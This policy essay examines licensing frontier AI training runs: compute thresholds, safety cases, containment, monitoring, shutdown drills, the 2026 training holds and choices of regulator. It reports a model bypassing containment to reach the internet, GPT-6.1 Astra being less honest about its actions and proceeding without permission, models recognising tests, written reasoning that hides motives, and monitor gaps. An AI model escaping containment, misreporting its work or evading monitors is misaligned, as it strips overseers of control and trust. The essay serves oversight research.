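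For a license meant to stop the first system capable of takeover, the compute saved by reusing an old model matters more when the new model surpasses the old one than when it only matches it. If the new model only matches the old one, an equally capable model already exists, and the authority has had its chance to refuse it. Pistillo and Villalobos report that reincarnation, which reuses an earlier agent to train a new one, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 15 when researchers matched the earlier agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when they surpassed it. If language models behave similarly, lowering the threshold tenfold would be more than this purpose requires.

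Under Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a distilled model's total would include the compute for the larger model it was distilled from. New York's RAISE Act is simpler. In the version that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe in *Beyond FLOPs*, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them. They note that SB 53 does not address distillation.

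Adding in the teacher's compute closes an obvious gap, but it can produce absurd totals. A student that took 10²³ FLOP to train would count as more than 2 × 10²⁶ if its teacher took 2 × 10²⁶, and so would every other student of the same teacher. A university that distilled a small model from a commercial one would need the same license as the company that built the original, and might not know the teacher's compute. New York's rule is easier to apply because the developer only has to know whether the teacher is a covered model, but using it to trigger licensing would still bring in many small projects.

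Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a powerful teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that is below the threshold. They say the success of this approach would depend heavily on how carefully regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models. Rules that apply when a model goes on the market can miss the teacher. A training license would cover it, because the developer would need permission to train the teacher even without planning to release it. Licensing requirements could be fairly light for students that only match a licensed teacher.

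Counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning would be less effective against developers that start from models below the threshold and repeatedly surpass them. Lowering the threshold would help, but the number of applicants would then grow quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴, and they conceded that cheap techniques could greatly increase the number of developers. Six people built Orca, a distilled model that used about a tenth of the compute of its teacher, ChatGPT. If the threshold had already fallen to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and officials cut it by another factor of ten for reused models, a developer would need a license for a run that cost about $200,000.

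## What a developer could prove before the model exists

A developer planning a run above the compute threshold would have to convince officials that the run is acceptably safe before there is a model to test. The closest comparison is permission to begin a drug trial in people, which depends on laboratory and animal tests, but there the drug already exists.

A developer could still offer a good deal of evidence before the run. Some would be a forecast about the model, based on smaller runs and the previous model's behavior. The rest would concern what already exists, such as the computers that will hold the model, the monitors that will watch it and the staff who can stop it. Officials could examine these thoroughly, but they could test them only against today's people and models, and the new model might be better at breaking out than any of them.

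### Forecasts from smaller runs

A developer can forecast a future model's loss better than its other properties, so a license application could include a loss prediction from a scaling law. Officials could also use the prediction as an alarm. If the loss fell well below the predicted curve halfway through the run, the model would be learning faster than expected, and officials would have a reason to halt the run.

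The forecast depends on models continuing to improve smoothly with scale, a pattern that nobody can fully explain. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why this happens, and Amodei answered that it was almost entirely an empirical fact. An applicant can show that the pattern has held so far, but has no theory that predicts where it will stop.

In November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

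perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers can forecast perplexity as well as loss, so officials could in principle apply a perplexity limit before a run. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The gains that perplexity misses matter most for takeover risk, because a model learns to plan and act mainly during reinforcement learning.

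Forecasts from small runs work worst when an ability appears abruptly. For example, in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, according to research cited in *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If all the small runs used too little compute to reach such a change, they would give no sign that it was coming.

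Small runs can also provide evidence about how a larger model would behave. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved. Officials can learn more from bad results than from good ones. If small models learn to cheat on their tasks, a larger model trained in the same way probably will too, and the developer should change the training. If small models behave well, they may be too weak to find ways to cheat, or to see any advantage in hiding it.

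### Tests of the previous model

Developers know much more about the last model they trained than about the next one. In its first safety framework, in 2023, OpenAI planned to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities before testing them, according to a summary in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. This gives a better idea of the worst a model can do, and may bring out abilities it would otherwise hold back. If a model cannot break into well-defended computers or copy itself even after this fine-tuning, a slightly larger model trained in the same way is unlikely to be capable of a takeover. The inference weakens as the two models differ more, and it fails if capability jumps in the next run.

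Tests of one model's behavior can also be a poor guide to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An authority that had relied on tests of GPT-6 Astra would have expected its successor to behave better than it did. OpenAI noticed the decline only because it had a finished model to test, and it hopes to put the same base model through further RL. A license for pre-training alone would therefore have settled very little about how the final model would behave.

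A model may also behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often this happens and block a run when the rate passes a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Researchers measure this partly by reading what a model writes while it reasons. OpenAI therefore wants developers to hide this reasoning from the automatic graders used in RL, so that training does not teach models to disguise it. Pachocki says the company designs its training to reduce this danger, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not always reflect their real motives.

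There are signs that this evidence is getting weaker. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to an open letter he wrote with two colleagues. If each generation is harder to monitor than the last, results from the previous model will overstate how well people can monitor the next one.

The previous model may also help train its successor by generating data or grading its attempts at tasks. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, so they can undo the effects. A license application should therefore name every model that will supply data or grades and give its test results. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training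 a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones. The delay gives its staff time to find problems before the model influences the next one.

### Security, containment and shutdown

Officials can test a company's defenses directly by hiring hackers to try to steal an existing model's parameters, also known as weights, from the computers that will hold the new model. The developer could not shut down a stolen copy. But its own staff need access to the weights to do their work, and a model might manipulate or impersonate one of them.

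Containment keeps a model from reaching anything outside its research environment. OpenAI wrote in November that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on containment. Before resuming training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its containment. Researchers gave the agents code and hints, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

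This was a serious search, but each flaw the agents found was also a hole in defenses the company was already using. Officials could estimate how many holes remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. The total would then be about 30, including five that neither team found. But if both teams were copies of one model, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate would be too low. A new model might also find flaws that the old one could not. Exame reports that OpenAI admits future models may find other gaps, and that its research systems are not physically disconnected from the outside.

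Shutdown is the easiest of these to rehearse. Under OpenAI's Control Room, every research job has its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission before the model produces output, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. A second model monitors the one in training and can order a stop. An authority could ask for unannounced drills with harmless jobs and time them. Such a drill might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop that failed on September 20.

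But if a model hides what it is doing, there may be no alert and so no order to stop, even if the drills went well. The developer therefore also needs separate evidence that its monitoring works, and a budget for it. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much compute as the activity they monitor. Officials could make this spending a condition of the license, because a company in a hurry might cut it.

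### Stopping the run for tests

A developer can also promise to pause the run at set points and test the unfinished model. The license would then depend less on forecasts, since officials would approve only the part of the run up to the next test. Several companies have voluntarily made such promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers had set conditions for halting development if they could not manage the risks.

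The distance between tests matters a great deal. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test its models at least every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's policy allowed a fourfold increase. Suppose a dangerous ability emerges while compute grows by a factor of j, and the developer tests the model every time compute grows by a factor of f. The number of tests certain to fall within that period is

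tests = ln j ÷ ln f, rounded down

| Growth in compute while the ability emerges | Testing at every doubling | Testing at every fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | at least 2 tests | at least 1 test |
| 3 times | at least 1 test | possibly none |
| 1.5 times | possibly none | possibly none |

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favored OpenAI's closer spacing of tests because risk could plausibly change over a threefold increase in compute or less. But testing at every doubling still leaves long gaps between tests. If the chips work at a steady speed, the last doubling takes half of the run. In a 90-day run, the model would train without a test from day 45 to the end, when it is most capable. Officials should therefore limit both the number of days and the increase in compute between tests.

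Frequent tests guard against sudden jumps in ability but not against concealment. Containment still works against a model that hides its aims, because it does not depend on the model being honest, but a jump in hacking ability could defeat it. An applicant who offers both has covered each weakness separately. Neither is much use against a model that suddenly becomes a much better hacker and conceals it, and this is the case that worries people who expect a sudden takeover.

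### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case organizes all this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about a particular activity in a particular setting, divides the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For a large RL run, the main claim might be that people will remain able to stop the model throughout the run. It could rest on these smaller claims:

- The model cannot reach any computer outside the research environment, as attempts to break out have shown.
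- If it does get out, monitors will alert staff within 30 minutes, as rehearsals with planted misbehavior have shown.
- Staff can stop the run before the damage becomes irreversible, as timed drills have shown.

OpenAI had a safety case for the run that went wrong on September 20. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company said it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitors raised an alert, so only the first assumption was wrong. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could say exactly what had failed. It added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked the access. It also abandoned that model, even though training had already been correctly penalizing the behavior. This counts against any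 safety case that relies on training a model not to escape.

Multiplying the failure rates of the layers in such an argument can understate the risk, because a model that became very good at hacking might defeat all of them at once. If containment, monitoring and shutdown each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. If there were also a 1% chance that such a model defeated all three, the overall risk would be at least 1%, ten times as high.

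*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a way to justify deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. During training, the context is the company's own research environment, so an argument that the run is safe does not cover staff later using the model for their work. A license based on that argument would have to end with training or require another safety case before internal deployment.

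British nuclear regulators require a safety case, an argument that a reactor will be safe, before a company starts building it. Engineers can calculate from known physics how a reactor will behave, and they know how often its pumps and valves fail because similar ones have run for decades. AI developers have no equivalent of either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

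Aviation also shows how a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork. An AI company with a good record and a run it badly wants to start could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI's guidelines address this by calling for written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

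The blogger thezvi objects that such documents list known failures and answer them one by one. A misaligned model, unlike a faulty valve, might search for a failure that engineers forgot to list. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a huge improvement if the company fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to count prevented escape attempts as incidents, which would give officials much more evidence about what models try to do. The licensing authority would have to impose that rule, because a company that reported every attempt would look worse than one that reported only successful escapes.

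### What ended the holds of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily held back training until they had better evidence of safety, as a licensing authority would require by law.

| Company and start | Training held back | Length | What the company wanted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | two weeks | stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
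| OpenAI, summer | its largest planned RL run | until August 28 | more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | all training of its most capable models | about 11 days | a closed gap and further attempts to break out |
| Anthropic, November | pre-training of its next model | at least six weeks | secure weights and better alignment |

When OpenAI announced on August 18 that its largest RL run was on hold, it did not say what test result would allow the run to resume. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the run on August 28. OpenAI itself had chosen the evidence, judged it and lifted the hold. The September 20 escape came about three weeks later, so whatever evidence satisfied OpenAI in August had not shown that its containment was sound.

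The guidelines OpenAI published in September would make approval harder. Several senior managers review each safety case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which lets leaders reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, reads the same documents and feels the same pressure from competitors. thezvi would like the board and the technical staff to have vetoes too.

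The September halt ended with the best evidence of the four, because it concerned defenses that OpenAI could attack and repair. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after closing the gap and fixing the flaws its agents had found. Exame points out that OpenAI itself judged these protections sufficient. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

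Outsiders also depend on company insiders who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and would weaken outside scrutiny. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

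In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will spend four months assessing claims that any safety case for the next run would need, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that people could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. It plans to publish its findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

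This is much less access than Altman promised in September, when he pledged to let evaluators work inside the company almost as employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

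Anthropic's delay comes closest to a pre-training license, because the company held back a model before its first large run without an incident forcing it to. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

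Outside experts could test the security of the weights now by trying to steal them. Deciding how much alignment progress is enough for a model that does not exist is much harder. METR examined how fast Anthropic was developing its models, not whether the next one is safe to train. Amodei has called for laws that would require risk assessments, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it, and worries that companies could satisfy the law with documents that do not guide what they do.

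Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a broader complaint in September after Anthropic announced an earlier temporary slowdown. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier," rather than decisions each company makes as it goes along. Anthropic says it will extend its current delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it can judge that progress itself and start the run without showing anyone else the evidence.

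## Who would decide, and what a wrong decision costs

If Anthropic had needed a license, it could not have ended its delay on its own judgment. Someone outside the company would have examined the evidence and decided whether the run could start. The reviewer would need to understand the evidence nearly as well as the company and have the legal power to check it.

### What the job would require

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing scheme modeled largely on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. A developer would apply before any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The application would describe the model's design and data, state how much compute each stage of training would use, and show that the data centers were secure. The developer would also forecast a range for the model's test scores at several points in the run. If the real scores fell outside the range, it would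 have to revise its later forecasts and might have to pause. Developers would have a reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too low would risk an interruption and forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary precautions.

A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior government inspectors would then check the application. It could demand any information it needed, as aviation and drug inspectors can. The authority would therefore hold every leading developer's most valuable secrets, and spies would have good reason to target it. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting the authority's information and vetting its staff.

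The regulator needs a legal right of access to models. British law did not require Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and in September 2026 the company decided not to. According to Fladgate, this was the first time a developer had done so with a major model.

Expertise is harder to arrange, because many of the people who understand training at this scale work for the companies that would apply for licenses. *AI Regulation*, an essay that assesses licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing, warns that computer scientists propose measures that may be illegal and lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. A licensing board would need both professions, and would have to pay its experts well enough that they were not seeking jobs with applicants.

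### Agencies, courts and an international body

The quickest option is to have an existing agency issue the licenses. *Certified Safe* puts its authority in the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories and has long guarded nuclear secrets, but says the Department of Commerce could also be relevant. Commerce already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, calls CAISI the likely home of American AI regulation and wants Congress to fund it through budget bills that a president finds hard to veto. The National Security Agency heads the voluntary testing program that Trump's June order created, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Its staff know a great deal about hacking, but the public would struggle to examine an intelligence agency's decisions.

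An existing department may also have a conflict of interest. Commerce promotes American industry, so it would be licensing companies that it is supposed to help. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A new agency would avoid the conflict but would have to hire its whole staff.

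A staff shortage will affect the decisions of whichever agency does the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate models. Under a license, an overworked authority would instead hold up safe runs along with dangerous ones. Companies would then press for a deadline after which a run could start automatically, and that would make the license little more than advance notice.

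Some proposals would not create a licensor. An opinion piece published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes that CAISI decide what counts as best practice. Companies that met CAISI's standard would be protected from some liability under state law. This would encourage good behavior, but CAISI could not stop a training run.

According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Jayapal's framework would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get congressional approval to operate, while a new authority would approve smaller companies. Congress has a stronger claim than any agency to accept a risk on the public's behalf. But its members could not evaluate training plans, and a vote on whether a company may operate is far too broad to settle whether one training run should go ahead.

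A court would be more independent. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would decide, and only the Department of Commerce could bring a case. A judge would hear both sides and would not need permanent technical staff. But the government would have to prove a foreseeable, near-term danger, which it could rarely do before training. Courts are better suited to reviewing refusals, where a judge would check whether officials had followed the law and given adequate reasons. Even that might take months, while the developer paid for idle chips.

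Belfield models his proposed international AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors, while IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Belfield's agency would likewise certify each country's regulatory system, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The treaty that Scher and his colleagues drafted goes further by requiring both the United States and China to approve each large post-training run. Neither government could then approve a dangerous run by one of its own companies without the other's consent, but each would have to show its companies' training code to its main rival.

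### Reactors and drug trials

Governments already license some activities before anyone can be sure they are safe. To build and run a nuclear reactor, American companies traditionally needed two approvals. They applied for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis of the design and site, and later for an operating license, which regulators based on the finished design. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both together, and inspectors then check that the completed plant matches what regulators approved.

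A reactor's construction permit and operating license resemble a license to train an AI model and a later license to deploy it. In both industries a few large companies plan expensive projects far ahead, and officials learn a lot between the first decision and the second. The history of reactors also suggests that the second license may be a weak safeguard. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Atomic Energy Commission permit construction of the Fermi 1 reactor, near Detroit, before the commission had settled whether it could operate safely. Justice William Douglas objected that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating license once the company had spent millions. Fermi 1 received its license, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. An AI developer that had spent a billion dollars on a model would press at least as hard for permission to deploy it.

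The comparison with nuclear reactors fails because an AI model can be dangerous before it is licensed for deployment. A reactor cannot melt down before anyone loads fuel, so its operating license comes before the serious risk. A model can act during reinforcement learning, before any decision about deployment, and someone who steals it can copy it. If an authority granted training licenses easily and relied on a second license to catch dangerous models, the second might come too late.

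Drug regulators handle uncertainty by starting with small trials. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The review can take up to 30 days for each phase, according to *Certified Safe*. If the FDA does not object within 30 days of the first application, the trial may begin without explicit approval. The company first gives the drug to a few dozen people and moves on to larger groups if the results are good. An AI authority could similarly approve a training run in stages, each conditional on tests of the unfinished model.

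But a drug trial confines most of the danger to people who have agreed to take part, and no such trial is possible for a takeover. Drug regulation has also been strengthened in response to disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. The law gave officials only 60 days to reject an application, and Congress strengthened their powers in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, which happened mostly abroad. An authority set up to prevent an irreversible takeover would need adequate powers from the beginning.

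### Two ways to be wrong

Officials can approve a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. They can reverse a mistaken refusal later, but by then the developer has lost money, the model's contributions to research and medicine have been delayed, and defenders have gone without a tool. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that carefully built AI is likely to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly.

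Suppose p is the chance that a run leads to a takeover, and a takeover would be K times as bad as refusing a safe run. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

p × K > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + K)

If K is 100, officials should refuse any run with a risk above about 1%. If K is 10,000, they should refuse any run above about 0.01%. No one could forecast risk precisely enough before training to tell 1% from 0.01%, so the decision would depend heavily on K, which is a judgment about values. That is a reason for lawmakers to set the acceptable level of risk in the law and leave the technical board to estimate whether a run falls below it.

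Even a good board would refuse many safe runs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 of every 100 proposed runs are dangerous, and that the board refuses 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. On average it would refuse 1.6 dangerous runs and 9.8 safe ones, so about six in seven refusals would be mistakes. It would also approve a dangerous run about once in 250 applications. Someone who thinks a takeover would end human control forever may accept those error rates, but companies would have a legitimate complaint about most of the refusals.

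The board would rarely find out which refusals were mistakes. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who would not approve thalidomide, was proved right because other countries sold the drug and thousands of children were born with severe defects. If officials refuse an AI run and nobody repeats it, they learn nothing about what the model would have done. If they approve a run with a 2% chance of disaster, it will probably go well, and people may conclude there was no danger.

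### When a rival trains the model instead

A refusal also does less good if someone else trains a similar model. Let p(leader) be the risk of takeover from the applicant's run, p(rival) the risk if a rival does it, and q the probability that a refusal leads the rival to do so. Refusal lowers the risk only when

p(leader) > q × p(rival)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader's run carries a 2% risk of takeover and a less careful rival's carries 4%. If q is the chance that the rival goes ahead after the leader is refused a license, refusal breaks even at q = 0.5. It reduces the risk from 2% to 1.6% if q is 0.4, and raises it to 2.4% if q is 0.6. But if the rival is as careful as the leader, refusal helps at any q below 1, so the objection depends on the rival being both more dangerous and likely to act.

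In the example, refusal looks better if the rival needs another year, during which safety methods improve. It also looks better if the rival was planning its own run anyway, because approving the leader's run then adds to the total risk.

| Invented case | Risk if officials approve | Risk if officials refuse |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4, rival's risk 4% | 2% | 1.6% |
| q = 0.6, rival's risk 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
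| q = 0.6, but delay cuts the rival's risk to 3% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Rival's chance of running is 0.6 after a refusal and 0.3 after an approval, with a risk of 4% | about 3.2% | 2.4% |

American rivals would need licenses too, so apart from secret runs, q depends mostly on foreign developers. The objection about China arises here. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that the size of the risk depends on who builds the AI and how, which implies that p(rival) could be much larger than p(leader). The inequality leaves out part of his concern, because an authoritarian government that kept full control of its AI could still use it to dominate other countries. Someone who fears that outcome as much as a takeover would have to add it to the rival's side of the inequality.

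But approving the leader's run does not guarantee a lead. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, China might also get the model the run produces, and could use it less carefully. Officials should therefore be satisfied that the company can protect the model's weights from theft before they approve a run to stay ahead of China.

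Export controls on chips also lower q, because a government that cannot get enough chips will find it harder to repeat a large run. An international agreement would lower q further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to regulate domestically first and seek a deal afterward. A country that already licensed its own developers could offer to keep refusing dangerous runs if others did the same. But until others agreed, its refusals would do good only when the inequality held.

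### Who gains power from a license

A licensing requirement could also protect the companies that already lead. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American antitrust law, said in September 2026 that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion of Amodei's request for permission to coordinate a slowdown, and he did not mention training licenses. But the same concern applies to licenses, because an established company can afford lawyers and safety staff that a newcomer cannot.

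Ferguson's general view of regulation rules out a license too. In a speech in Seoul, Ferguson (2025) called himself a "cop on the beat" rather than a central planner. He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur* reports that he told lawmakers the agency would "address problems as they arise". This approach works for harms people can repair afterward, but it offers no defense against a takeover that leaves nobody able to respond.

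Supporters usually answer the complaint that licensing favors incumbents by exempting small companies. Under the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. That removes most of the burden on newcomers, but a small company with very efficient methods could still train a dangerous model. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would cover more such companies. This would make licensing a stronger defense against takeover, but it would also make the complaint about incumbents more justified.

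The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing altogether in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2023). They thought malicious developers would ignore the rule, and that enforcing it would require increasingly harsh surveillance as training became cheaper. In their view, licensing would gain a few years at most, while giving the licensed companies power over the market and over policy debates, where they could dismiss critics as outsiders without expertise.

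A few years would be worth a great deal to someone who expects a sudden takeover, if researchers used them to make AI safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of cheap training was Falcon, an open model trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. They estimated that this cost less than $1 million. At 40% utilization, the run used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of ControlAI's threshold, so Falcon would not have needed a license. But their point about falling costs still holds, because the same money buys a more capable model each year.

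They also warned that if thousands of applications depend on one company's model, a single security flaw affects all of them. This matters for takeover as well as competition, because many systems could fail at once. They would rather have academics, companies and nonprofit groups develop and evaluate the best models together.

Developers who publish their models' parameters have a particular reason to object to licensing. A training license would not forbid publication, and most people who adapt an open model use too little compute to need a license themselves. But a developer could not promise to shut down a model that anyone can download, so an authority worried about takeover would probably demand much stronger evidence from applicants who planned to publish. If it always refused them, the best open models would come only from countries without licensing, and the inequality would apply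 to those models too. The authority could instead license the training and decide on publication later, when it could test the model.

Licensing also gives the licensor power. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts how OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June 2026, two weeks after the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The government had published no standard for these decisions. The article warns that a president could block one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

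A training license would give officials this kind of power earlier, over models that the public had never seen and could not ask for. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress require disclosure of any restriction, let companies challenge it in court, and perhaps let Congress override it. Disclosure would have to leave out trade secrets, but officials could still publish their reasons and how long each application took, which would help outsiders notice favoritism. An override is riskier for a license meant to prevent takeover. Congress could protect a company that a president was punishing, but it could also approve a run that the technical board had good reason to refuse.

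## Detecting unlicensed training runs

A developer that expected to be refused a license could start training without applying for one, and officials would then have to find and stop the run before the model became dangerous. Their best clue would be the run's size, because a very large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

### How many chips a run needs

At about 35% utilization, an Nvidia H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes

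10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.3 million chip-days

or 33 days on 100,000 chips. With its share of the server around it, an H100 draws roughly a kilowatt, so those chips would need about 100 megawatts (MW). A developer willing to wait 90 days could use fewer.

| Size of run | Chip-days | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 million | 37,000 | 37 MW |
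| 10²⁵ FLOP | 330,000 | 3,700 | 3.7 MW |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 99,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 33,000 | 370 | 0.4 MW |

A 37 MW data center is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data center of that size may cover only 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on such small buildings. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a program found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

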